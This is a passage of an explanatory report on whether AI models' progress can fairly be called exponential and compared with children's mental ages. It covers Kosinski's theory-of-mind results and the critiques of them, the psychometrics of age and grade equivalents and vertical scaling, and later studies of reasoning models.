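# How fast AI models improve from one generation to the next, and how that compares with human learning

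## What does it mean to say that AI improves exponentially while people learn slowly?

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict which word comes next. With some further tuning, it can answer questions, write code and carry on a conversation. The best-known series is from the American company OpenAI, which released GPT-1 in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released to the public in November 2022, first ran on GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3. The series has progressed quickly, and people often compare it to a growing child. One version of the comparison describes GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a bright high-school student. People who make this comparison usually add that AI improves exponentially while people learn slowly.

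In this report, a model generation is a newly trained or substantially retrained model that replaces an earlier one from the same or a rival developer. Retrained models count because versions with the same product name can differ greatly in capability. Between 2020 and 2022, for example, OpenAI released three versions of its largest GPT-3, and the last was far more capable than the first. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable at the time of its release, so GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 and stopped being one later.

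A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One example is MATH, a collection of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, reports in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the best models solved about 5% of the problems when MATH came out in 2021, about 50% by the middle of 2022, and over 90% by the time he was writing. At that point a benchmark is near saturation, which means the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

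A reasoning model is trained, largely by rewarding successful answers (reinforcement learning), to work through a problem at length before it replies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a system that combines a fast model for most questions with a reasoning model for harder ones, so a single ability level doesn't describe GPT-5 as a whole.

### The growth charts

The comparison of AI models to nine-year-olds dates from February 2023. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski (2023) gave several models short stories that test whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief. The January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70% of the tasks, which Kosinski compared with the performance of seven-year-olds. GPT-3.5 solved 93%, which he compared with that of nine-year-olds.

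Press coverage broadened the claim. The headline of TechRadar's *ChatGPT is only 2 months old* went on to say the chatbot had "a brain of a 9-year old". IFLScience's *ChatGPT Passes Theory Of Mind Test With Skill Of A 9-Year-Old Kid* was more specific because its title named the test. The subtitle of Discover's *AI Chatbot Spontaneously Develops A Theory of Mind* (2023) attributed the nine-year-old's score to GPT-3, although the article correctly names GPT-3.5. Kosinski had compared scores on forty stories of two types and had not measured other abilities, such as vocabulary, arithmetic or memory.

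A few weeks later, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin used the same result to argue that AI was improving exponentially. They are co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, an American organisation known for its criticism of social media, which lists their talk, "The A.I. Dilemma", under 5 April 2023. They told the audience that GPT had the "strategy level" of a four-year-old in 2020, of a seven-year-old in January 2022 and almost that of a nine-year-old by November, which made two years of development in 11 months. They said that everything they had described so far was on an exponential curve, and that feedback would produce a "double exponential" one, because models had begun to generate their own training data and to speed up computer code.

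The speakers' numbers match the paper only loosely. "Strategy level" was their own phrase for a test of false beliefs. Kosinski's February text doesn't mention a four-year-old level. It says the first GPT-3 solved about 30% of the tasks, fewer than five-year-olds, who solved 43%. In March, after GPT-4 came out, Kosinski revised the paper and lowered the ages to three and a half for the first GPT-3, six for the January 2022 version and seven for GPT-3.5. On the revised figures, the models gained one year of age in about 11 months, roughly the same rate as a child.

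In June 2024, Aschenbrenner compared models to school stages instead of ages: GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler, and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He openly used a loose criterion, asking what had impressed people about each model when it was new and at what age a child would have impressed them by doing the same. He called comparisons between AI and human intelligence "difficult and flawed" but thought this one was informative.

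His essay describes exponential growth in "effective compute", not in the school stages. Effective compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, adjusted for better algorithms, which get more out of each calculation. He estimated that hardware and algorithms each increased it roughly threefold a year (about half an order of magnitude), or about tenfold together. From that trend he inferred, "roughly, qualitatively", that another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler should arrive by 2027.

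In the same month, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, offered a different set of human comparisons in a talk to about 200 people at Dartmouth's engineering school (Golec, 2024, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*). *GPT-5 will have ‘Ph.D.-level’ intelligence* (Larsen, 2024) quotes her most fully. She said GPT-3 was "maybe toddler-level intelligence", GPT-4 was more like a smart high-schooler, and the next couple of years would bring "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks". Asked for a date, she said a year and a half, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. She added that the systems were not at human level in a lot of tasks. Larsen's headline omits both that remark and the words "for specific tasks".

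Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave his version at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. In the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* he recalls that GPT-3 "sort of felt to me like talking to a high school student" and GPT-4 like talking to a college student, while GPT-5 was the first to feel like a PhD-level expert on any topic. (A month earlier Elon Musk had called his company's model Grok "better than PhD level in everything".)

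Side by side, the charts look like this:

| Who | First GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | What comes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski, February 2023 | below a five-year-old | not tested | none given |
| Kosinski, March 2023 | three and a half years | better than a seven-year-old | none given |
| Harris and Raskin, 2023 | four-year-old | not yet released | a "double exponential" |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | elementary schooler | smart high-schooler | perhaps a PhD or expert by 2027 |
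| Murati, in Larsen, 2024 | toddler | smart high-schooler | PhD for specific tasks |
| Altman, in the BBC report, 2025 | high-school student | college student | PhD-level expert (GPT-5) |

GPT-3 has been compared to a toddler, a four-year-old, an elementary schooler and a high-school student. The comparisons differ partly because Kosinski scored one narrow ability, while Murati and Altman, who were both running the company that built the models, were giving impressions. "GPT-3" also may not always mean the same version (Aschenbrenner specified that he had the "clunky old" one in mind). But how fast the growth looks depends on the starting age. GPT-4 came out a little under three years after GPT-3. If a toddler is two and a smart high-schooler is seventeen, Murati's comparison implies fifteen years of growing up in that time. If Altman's high-school student is sixteen and his college student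 is twenty, his implies four years, which is hardly faster than an actual student.

### What "exponential" means

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period:

y(t) = y₀ + a·t

Here y₀ is the starting value, t is time and a is the amount added per unit of time. Someone who learns ten Spanish words a day and forgets none has a vocabulary that grows linearly.

Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period:

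y(t) = y₀ · 2^(t/T)

A quantity y grows exponentially when its rate of growth is always proportional to its present size. This can be written as dy/dt = k·y, where k is a fixed growth rate, and the doubling time is T = ln 2 / k. The rate can be small. Savings at 2% interest grow exponentially but take about 35 years to double. Because "exponential" describes the shape of a curve, exponential growth can be slow, although the slogan uses the two words as opposites.

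In superexponential growth, the growth rate k rises over time, so the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Harris and Raskin's "double exponential", taken literally, is superexponential growth in which k rises exponentially: k(t) = k₀·e^(bt), with b greater than zero.

Hyperbolic growth is a more violent case:

y(t) = C / (t* − t)

Hyperbolic growth follows the formula C/(t* − t), where C is a constant and t* is a fixed date. The growth rate is 1/(t* − t), and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With eight years to go until t*, the next four doublings take four years, two years, one year and six months. At t* the formula gives infinity. No real quantity reaches infinity, so anyone who fits a hyperbola to data is also predicting that the pattern will break before t*.

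Doubling times are easier to compare once they become yearly factors. If T is in months, the factor per year is 2^(12/T). Take 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months, the sort of values that arise in the work of METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can finish:

- T = 7 gives 2^1.71, or about 3.3 times a year.
- T = 4.3 gives 2^2.79, or about 6.9 times a year.
- T = 3.6 gives 2^3.33, or about 10 times a year.

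Over two years, the same three rates multiply the starting value by about 11, 48 and 100. Changes in the doubling time that look small have large effects because halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor.

Growth at a constant exponential rate can look like a sudden take-off, depending on how it is charted. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, reaching 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32. The yearly additions are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. On an ordinary chart, where equal heights stand for equal amounts, the line gets steeper every year and seems to take off near the right-hand edge. If the chart ended two years earlier and its vertical axis were shrunk to fit, the line would seem to take off two years earlier. On a logarithmic chart, where equal heights stand for equal multiples, the same data form a straight line, which would bend upward only if the growth rate were rising.

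### What kind of scale a ladder is

All of these formulas assume that y is a number on which one can do arithmetic, and not every number qualifies.

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which shows the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not "twice as hot" as 10, because the zero point is a convention. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, a rise of 36% instead of 100%. Length, weight, money and elapsed time are measured on ratio scales, which have equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as much" and "3% a year" are meaningful.

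Exponential growth, in the plain sense, means growth by a constant percentage in each period, so measuring it requires a ratio scale. An interval scale can still show whether the steps are getting bigger, but an ordinal scale can't. Preschool, elementary school, high school and PhD appear to form an ordinal scale, because nobody has established that the step from preschooler to elementary schooler equals the step from high-schooler to PhD.

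Ability isn't proportional to age, even though ages in years look like a more promising scale because age is a length of time. A nine-year-old has lived three times as long as a three-year-old but isn't three times as good at understanding other people. Suppose the four-year-old level in Harris and Raskin's talk is dated to May 2020, when the first GPT-3 came out, the seven-year-old level to January 2022, and the nine-year-old level to 11 months after that. Progress then sped up from 1.8 to about 2.2 years of age per calendar year, but its percentage rate fell from about 40% to about 32% a year. Whether the models were accelerating depends on which calculation is right, and the ages alone aren't enough to decide that.

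### Three claims in one slogan

"AI improves exponentially while people learn slowly" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One part of the claim is that some measure of AI grows exponentially. Anyone who says this has to name the measure, show that percentage changes in it are meaningful, and show that its doubling time has stayed about the same. Aschenbrenner's effective compute is a candidate, but it measures what goes into a model, and its growing at a constant rate doesn't by itself determine how fast models' capabilities grow.

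Another claim is that the growth rate is rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Harris and Raskin predicted this with their double exponential, and people often mean it when they say that AI is "accelerating". Strictly speaking, it contradicts exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant. Evidence for it would have to show that doubling times, measured in the same way, are getting shorter.

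A growth curve for AI can't establish the remaining claim, that AI learns faster than a person, without a matching curve for people. The comparison is also odd because a child is one learner who changes over the years, whereas GPT-4 is a different model that replaced GPT-3. "Faster" can mean more progress per calendar year or more progress from the same amount of material. Aschenbrenner, who expects very rapid progress, likens a model in training to somebody skimming a dense mathematics textbook at great speed, and he notes that Meta's Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). Such a model could learn far more than a student in a year but far less from each page.

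## How is a child's mental growth measured, and what does "the level of age nine" mean?

A growth curve for people has to come from children's test scores, which psychologists have been converting into ages for more than a century. In 1905 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published an intelligence test to identify children who needed special help at school. They wanted a method that didn't depend on teachers' judgment (Moses, 2025, *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*). They assembled short tasks of increasing difficulty and, in a 1908 revision, grouped them by age, from three to thirteen. A child's mental age was roughly the highest age whose tasks the child could pass, with some credit for passing harder ones.

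Binet and Simon knew that this gave them only a ranking. In a passage that Moses quotes, they wrote that intellectual qualities "cannot be measured as linear surfaces are measured", but that for practical purposes their classification would do as a measure. In 1925 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone put all their questions on one continuous scale and found them "unduly bunched at certain ranges and rather scarce at other ranges", which meant that the steps between mental ages were uneven.

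In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age, because being a year behind matters more at four than at twelve. A four-year-old with a mental age of three gets 0.75, and a twelve-year-old with a mental age of eleven gets 0.92. The American psychologist Lewis Terman multiplied the ratio by 100, which gave the original IQ:

IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age

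This formula fails once growth slows down. Suppose average scores on a test stop rising at sixteen. A perfectly average forty-year-old then has a mental age of sixteen and an IQ of 40. The spread of the ratios also differed between ages, so an IQ of 120 could be rarer at one age than at another. Test makers eventually gave up the ratio and compared people with their own age group instead:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average for that age) / (standard deviation for that age)

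The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.

The newer formula works better for comparing children of the same age, but it doesn't show growth. An average child has an IQ of 100 at six, at nine and at sixteen, despite learning a great deal in between. A language model doesn't belong to an age group, so anyone placing one on a human growth chart has to go back to something like mental age.

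### What an age-equivalent score is

The modern version of mental age is the age-equivalent score. A publisher gives a test to a large sample of children and finds the median (middle) score at each age. A person's age equivalent is the age whose median matches their score. In an example from Riverside Insights' *WJ IV age and grade equivalents vs. standard scores and percentile ranks*, the median for children aged exactly eleven is 600, so anyone who scores 600 has an age equivalent of eleven. Grade-equivalent scores do the same with school grades and months, so 9.3 stands for the third month of ninth grade.

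Suppose the median scores on a 40-word vocabulary test are 18 at age six, 22 at seven, 25 at eight and 27 at nine. A six-year-old whose parents read to her every night scores 27, so her age equivalent is nine. But on tests of arithmetic and memory it would be six, because nobody has taught her to multiply and she can repeat back only as many digits as other six-year-olds. Even her vocabulary may not be much like a nine-year-old's, because she could score 27 by knowing "stegosaurus" and "galleon" but not "receipt".

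The same thing happens with school grades. SUNY Cortland, a college in New York State, describes a sixth-grader who takes the sixth-grade test and gets a grade equivalent of 9.3 without answering any questions from the ninth-grade test. Kosinski's nine-year-old level for GPT-3.5 was also an age equivalent.

The median also hides how much children of one age differ. By definition, about half of all nine-year-olds score below the level of age nine. According to Brookes Publishing's *TILLS Frequently Asked Question*, the average range of grade equivalents among seventh- and eighth-graders runs from about fifth to tenth grade. This has practical consequences in the American states that use age equivalents to decide which toddlers get early help. Gladfelter, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Misidentification Potential when Using Percent Developmental Delay*, checked the scoring tables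 of six tests for children up to three. They found 2,445 combinations of scores that could deny help to children whom comparison with their own age group would identify as delayed, and 3,037 that could give help to children within the normal range. (They counted possible scores and not actual children, so these figures don't tell us how often the mistakes happen.)

Some of the strongest warnings about age and grade equivalents come from the companies that publish them. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* advises against using them for diagnosis or placement, and against adding, subtracting or averaging them. In a 1981 resolution, the International Reading Association urged testers to "abandon" grade equivalents, as MetaMetrics notes in *The Hippocratic Oath and Grade Equivalents*. MetaMetrics has an interest in the matter because it sells a rival reading scale,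 but the resolution is real. People still use grade levels loosely, and Reinking and Smagorinsky (2026) complain in *How we should better comprehend ‘grade-level’ reading* of misinformation from educators, journalists and policymakers.

### A year is worth less as children get older

Pearson's main example is the third edition of the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test. A raw score of 50 corresponds to an age of exactly four years, and 55 to four years and four months. A score of 165 corresponds to sixteen years and four months, and 170 to eighteen years and two months. The same five-point difference therefore represents four months of growth at about age four and 22 months at about age sixteen.

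School tests show the same thing on a larger scale. Hill, Bloom and colleagues (2007), in *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research*, collected results from seven American reading tests and six maths tests that publishers had given to national samples. For each pair of neighbouring grades, they subtracted the lower grade's average from the higher one's and divided the difference by the standard deviation. On one reading test, the average rose from 550 at the end of kindergarten to 614 a year later. The standard deviation was about 46, so the gain was about 1.4 standard deviations.

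The first two columns of figures below are their averages across tests. The last column, calculated from the reading gains, is the time an average pupil of that age would take to improve by 0.3 standard deviations.

| School year (spring to spring) | Reading gain | Maths gain | Time to gain 0.3 in reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten to grade 1 | 1.52 | 1.14 | 2 months |
| Grade 1 to 2 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 4 months |
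| Grade 2 to 3 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| Grade 5 to 6 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 11 months |
| Grade 8 to 9 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 15 months |
| Grade 11 to 12 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 5 years |

The five-year figure in the bottom row is unreliable. The margin of error on the last reading gain is 0.11, so the true gain could be zero, in which case no amount of time would be enough. But the same improvement clearly corresponds to a few weeks of schooling at one end of the table and more than a year at the other.

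The twelve yearly reading gains from the end of kindergarten to the end of high school add up to about 5.3 standard deviations. About 3.1 of those come by the end of third grade, when American children are about nine. A learner that started at kindergarten level and improved by one standard deviation every year would take about three years to get through the first three grades, and then a little over two years to get through the other nine. On a chart of grade levels, its progress would jump from about one grade a year to about four, even though it improved at a constant rate. An AI model that improved steadily on such a test would seem to accelerate for the same reason.

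Hill and colleagues urge caution about the slowdown because tests for the upper grades may not match what schools teach there, and because the weakest students drop out before the end. A seventeen-year-old who is learning chemistry and Spanish may gain little on a general reading test. They also compared different children in different grades instead of following the same ones. Bloom, Hill and colleagues checked this in *Performance Trajectories and Performance Gaps as Achievement Effect-Size Benchmarks for Educational Interventions* (2008), using records from two large school districts to follow individual pupils. The gains were broadly similar, except between ninth and tenth grade, where dropping out probably distorted the comparison. Scammacca, Fall and Roberts found in *Benchmarks for Expected Annual Academic Growth for Students in the Bottom Quartile* (2015) that yearly gains also shrink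 among the lowest-scoring quarter of pupils.

The harder problem is that, as Bloom and colleagues say in a footnote, they didn't investigate whether the tests' units are equal at different ages. If a point stands for more reading ability in twelfth grade than in first grade, the slowdown could be partly an illusion.

### How different methods produce different growth

Those units come from vertical scaling, which puts tests for different ages on one scale. Third- and fourth-graders take different tests, so test makers include some of the same questions in both.

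Briggs's *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* demonstrates the procedure with simulated pupils in grades three to six. Each grade takes 20 questions and shares ten of them with the next grade. Briggs first analyses each grade separately, setting its average ability to zero. The ten questions that grades three and four share are 0.82 units harder on the third-grade scale than on the fourth-grade one. Since the questions are identical, the fourth-graders must be 0.82 units ahead on average. The same comparison gives gains of 0.57 from grade four to five and 0.40 from grade five to six, so sixth-graders are about 1.78 units ahead of third-graders. The simulation used gains of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the estimates are close to the true values.

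The method relies on item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a person of ability θ who faces a question of difficulty b has these odds of getting it right:

odds = e^(θ − b)

(Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.)

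On the θ scale, Briggs's pupils gain less each year. But we could just as well measure them by their odds of correctly answering one particular question, say one with b = 0. An average pupil's odds are 1 in third grade, 2.2 in fourth, 4.1 in fifth and 6.0 in sixth. The yearly gains on this scale are 1.2, 1.8 and 2.0, so the same children with the same answers gain more each year. Both scales put the children in the same order, and we can't determine from the test results which one has the "real" units.

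On a grade-equivalent scale the same children would do neither, because the average child gains exactly one grade a year by definition. Schulz and Nicewander argue in *Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* (1997) that tests only rank performances, so two equally acceptable scales can support opposite conclusions about growth. The choice of scale also affects how far apart children seem to be. When Schulz and Nicewander assumed a constant spread of ability on the θ scale and converted it to grade equivalents, the standard deviation rose from 0.68 grades in first grade to 2.0 in twelfth.

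They illustrate this with height, using measurements of 160 boys on their birthdays from three to eighteen. The average boy grew 7.3 centimetres between his third and fourth birthdays and only 1.0 centimetre between his seventeenth and eighteenth, but in age equivalents he grew by one year both times. An eighteen-year-old one standard deviation shorter than average is about 172 centimetres tall, close to the average for fifteen-year-olds. His "height age" is three years behind, but he's an ordinary, slightly short young man. We can check a height age against centimetres, but we can't check a reading age that way.

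In practice, test makers' methods disagree less than they could. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* (Briggs and Weeks, 2009) built eight scales from the same Colorado reading tests. The amount of growth measured depended on the method, but all eight scales showed growth slowing. That is decent evidence that the slowdown doesn't come from one particular procedure. It doesn't establish which units are right, because all eight scales came from item response theory and none used odds as its unit. Indices of AI capability that use the same statistics have the same problem.

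The choice of questions also affects how much growth a test shows. Moses gives the example of division, which schools may teach in grades three and four. A test with a lot of division will show fast growth in those years and slower growth afterwards, while a test with a lot of algebra would show a different pattern. Moses also cites a description of vertical scales as a "ruler that bends".

### When equal scores mean equal ability

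Joining two tests through shared questions works only if those questions behave the same way for both groups. This condition is called measurement invariance. It requires that two people of equal ability have the same chance of answering a question correctly, whichever group they belong to:

P(correct | ability, group) = P(correct | ability)

A child in India is more likely to correctly answer "How many balls are there in seven overs of cricket?" than an American child who is equally good at arithmetic, because the Indian child probably knows that an over has six balls. If a test contains many such questions, an Indian child and an American child with the same total score don't have the same ability in arithmetic.

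Invariance can also fail between ages. The question "What is 7 × 8?" may test reasoning in a seven-year-old who has to work it out, but memory in a ten-year-old who has learned the tables. Moses describes the assumption that questions work alike across ages and grades as strong and potentially unrealistic, even though the children being compared are only a few years apart and go to the same kind of schools.

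The gap between a child and a language model is much wider. A fair comparison would need the same questions, equivalent instructions and the same scoring rules. A harder requirement is that questions that are difficult for children also be difficult for models, and by similar amounts. Researchers could check this by estimating each question's difficulty separately from children's and models' answers, then comparing the estimates. Suppose a model fails some questions that most four-year-olds pass and passes others that most twelve-year-olds fail. It might get the same total score as the average nine-year-old without performing like one.

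If a test and its answers have been on the internet for years, a model may have seen them in training, so its score could reflect recall while a child's reflects understanding. The check would also need answers to individual questions from many children and many different models. Asking one model a thousand times gives a better estimate of that model but still counts as only one test-taker.

Even a test that passed all these checks would support a claim about only one ability, such as understanding false beliefs. We can guess much more about a nine-year-old from a single score because children's abilities tend to grow together as they get older and go through school. A model hasn't developed that way, so researchers would have to show that its score on one test also predicts its other abilities.

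## Where did "the level of a nine-year-old" come from, and did it hold up?

Kosinski's comparison with nine-year-olds rested on false-belief tasks, stories in which a character is wrong about the facts. In one, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, can't see inside and reads the label. Someone who follows the story knows Sam expects chocolate, but very young children tend to say he expects popcorn, because that's what is in the bag.

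Psychologists call this an unexpected-contents task. In the other classic type, unexpected transfer, someone moves an object while a character is away. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. A reader who understands the story will expect John to look in the basket when he comes home. Both types date from the 1980s, and psychologists use them to study theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe.

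Kosinski had research assistants write 20 new stories of each type. After each story, the model had to complete three sentences, one about the facts and two about the character's belief. For the sentence about what Sam believed was in the bag, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Kosinski then swapped the popcorn and the chocolate and tested the model again. He counted a task as solved only if all six answers were right. GPT-3.5 solved all 20 transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 contents tasks, or 93% overall. To check that the model wasn't just reacting to how often certain words appeared, he shuffled the words of one story of each type 10,000 times. It then gave the right pattern of answers only 3% of the time for the popcorn story and 11% for the cat story, slightly worse than guessing.

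### How the age changed between versions

Kosinski revised the paper several times over the next 21 months. He renamed it *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, and the journal PNAS published it in October 2024. These are the main results:

| Version | What a model had to get right | GPT-3, January 2022 | GPT-3.5, November 2022 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | the story and its reverse | 70%, age seven | 93%, age nine | not tested |
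| March 2023 | the story and its reverse | 70%, age six | 90%, age seven | 95%, above age seven |
| Published in 2024 | eight versions of each story | 5%, no age given | 20%, below age three | 75%, age six |

The models' scores barely changed between the two early versions of the paper, so the ages fell because the children's averages had changed. A typical seven-year-old's score was about 70% in the February version and about 90% in the March version. Kosinski's first set of children's averages came from a single 2012 study, while the published paper uses a review of 178 studies. Neither set is obviously wrong, since children's scores depend on which children psychologists test and how.

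The fall from 90% to 20% had two causes. Reviewers found problems in the stories, and once Kosinski had corrected them, GPT-3.5 solved only 24 of the 40 tasks (60%). He then added three true-belief controls, small changes to the story that leave the character with no false belief. In the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag really contains. Sam should expect popcorn in all three. A model that always repeats the label gets the original story right but fails two of the controls. With these controls and the reversed versions, each task consisted of eight stories and 16 questions, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve the task. GPT-3.5 solved eight of the 40 tasks with the controls added.

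This was a much better test of the models, but it made the ages harder to defend, because the children in those 178 studies hadn't taken it. Kosinski acknowledges that the scoring is stricter than is usual with people. A child who answers each story correctly nine times out of ten, with independent mistakes, would get all eight right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Children also get true-belief stories wrong, and Kosinski cites research on this error in four- to six-year-olds. If six-year-olds had taken the 16-question test, their average might well have been far below 75%, in which case GPT-4's estimated age would have been above six.

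GPT-4's equivalent age also differs between the two types of task. It solved 90% of the contents tasks but only 60% of the transfer tasks, so by the same children's averages it would be about seven on the first and younger than six on the second. Kosinski argues that a single ability explains both, because models that did well on one type also did well on the other (the correlation was 0.98). But most of his eleven models solved no tasks, so the correlation depends on a few models from one company.

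Later authors have mixed up these results. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) gives the published figure for GPT-4, a six-year-old's performance. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still lists GPT-3.5 at the level of a nine-year-old but puts GPT-4 at six to seven, which makes the newer model look two or three years behind the older one.

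### Altered stories and familiar tests

Within weeks of the first version, critics had found the weakness that the controls exposed. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023), a Harvard psychologist, changed the bag in the popcorn story to transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't matter, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability when completing the sentence about her belief. The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 97% when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label. In the cat story, Ullman asked about Mark's belief instead of John's. Mark had moved the cat to the box himself, but GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that he thought it was in the basket.

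The results weren't completely one-sided. When Ullman asked about the transparent bag indirectly, with a sentence about what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 preferred "popcorn", 58% to 36%. He had first reported "chocolate" for that sentence too, but later found that he had typed an extra space in the story. The corrected result counts slightly against his argument, but a model isn't very reliable if an extra space can change its answer.

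Ullman thinks failures like these should count for more than average scores. Suppose a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right, such as 5 × 5, and then completely fails at 213 × 261. We wouldn't say it had mastered 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests it had memorised answers instead of learning a method.

In BLOG@CACM's *How Not to Test GPT-3*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suggested that the memorised answers might have come from GPT-3's training data. They pointed out that scientific articles had cited the two original papers on these tasks more than 11,000 times, and that at least seven English Wikipedia articles discuss the experiments. GPT-3's training data included all of Wikipedia, so the model had probably been trained on descriptions of these tasks, which a three-year-old wouldn't have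 read. Researchers call it contamination when test material gets into the training data. Marcus and Davis also reported that ChatGPT failed a version about a bookmark and another in Spanish.

Kosinski answers both objections in the published paper. On contamination, he says the models are unlikely to have seen these stories, because an assistant wrote them in August 2021 and the training data was all collected before September 2021. The models had surely seen similar stories, but he thinks that models, like children, develop theory of mind by learning from stories about people with different beliefs. A memorised ending also wouldn't help with the controls, where a small change to the story reverses the right answer.

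He objects that Ullman picked two of the 40 tasks and wrote eight altered versions that GPT-3.5 failed, which doesn't establish how often it fails in general. A failure can also have a cause other than a lack of the ability being tested. Poor children have missed a question on an intelligence test because they didn't know what a regatta was, and GPT-3.5 may similarly not have understood "transparent".

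The regatta reply could explain the plastic bag, but not the friend's advice or the question about Mark. Kosinski's own controls also supplied the larger sample that he said Ullman lacked. They showed that two-thirds of GPT-3.5's successes on the corrected stories disappeared when the character had no false belief, so Ullman was right about the model behind the nine-year-old claim. He was less right about GPT-4, which solved all eight versions of three-quarters of the tasks. Marcus and Davis were right that the pattern was familiar, but they overstated their case by suggesting that Kosinski had reused the original test materials.

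### Children and models on the same tests

All of these ages come from comparing models with children tested in other studies. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) instead gave the same tests to 11 models and 73 Dutch and international-school children aged seven to ten. They asked open questions, including "Why?", and gave two points for a good explanation and one for the right answer. They also rewrote most of the stories, first changing only names and objects, then inventing new situations that tested the same thing.

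The seven- and eight-year-olds took a cat-and-basket type of test and a harder, second-order version, which asks what one character thinks another character thinks. They also took the Strange Stories, about white lies, sarcasm and other things people don't mean literally. In one, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas gets a pile of books and says she's delighted. The nine- and ten-year-olds took an unpublished version of a test that used longer stories with several layers of belief.

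GPT-4 scored above the children overall, and most of the other models scored below them. But on completely new second-order stories, GPT-4 scored well below the seven- and eight-year-olds. New wording hardly changed the larger models' scores on the Strange Stories, perhaps because novels and internet forums contain many examples of sarcasm and white lies.

The model Kosinski compared to a nine-year-old, which van Duijn and colleagues list as GPT-3, is the hardest to assign an age. It scored surprisingly low on the false-belief stories, but well above the seven- and eight-year-olds on all but the easiest of the Strange Stories. On the layered stories it scored below the nine- and ten-year-olds. Van Duijn and colleagues think the low false-belief scores came from their open questions, because Kosinski had only asked the model to finish a sentence. If so, the change in question format lowered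 the model's apparent mental age by several years.

The test format also affected the children. The seven- and eight-year-olds averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on the simple false-belief stories, although children that age usually do much better. They had to read from a screen, type their answers and explain them, so some of GPT-4's lead may be due to better reading and typing. Even a direct comparison with children gives an age level only for the test format used.

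### What newer models can do

Researchers soon began comparing models with adults. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people and found that it performed at or above their level on false beliefs, misdirection and indirect requests. It struggled to recognise faux pas, where somebody says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to an answer. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* tested models on questions with two to six layers of mental states, and GPT-4 did about as well as adults.

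Those tests still used short stories with questions, a format familiar to models. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's paper, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for transparent-container checks and for tasks with "radically different patterns" from the published ones. Three studies from 2026 partly provide them.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave the 2023 tests to reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude. They also wrote new alterations based on Ullman's, since later models might have been trained on his published ones. The reasoning models answered more consistently than other models when the wording or story changed. The researchers attribute this to greater reliability in finding the right answer and see no sign of a fundamentally new kind of reasoning about minds.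 Claude was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off completely, so it's hard to tell how much of the other models' robustness came from reasoning.

In the second study, *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), models had to create beliefs instead of describing them. A goal might be to make one character wrongly believe that an object is in a certain room. The model could move objects and send characters in and out, but it couldn't talk to them. To make Liam think the coffee machine is still in the kitchen, for instance, the model might let him see it there, send him out and then move it. Some goals combined several beliefs, or involved one character's belief about another's.

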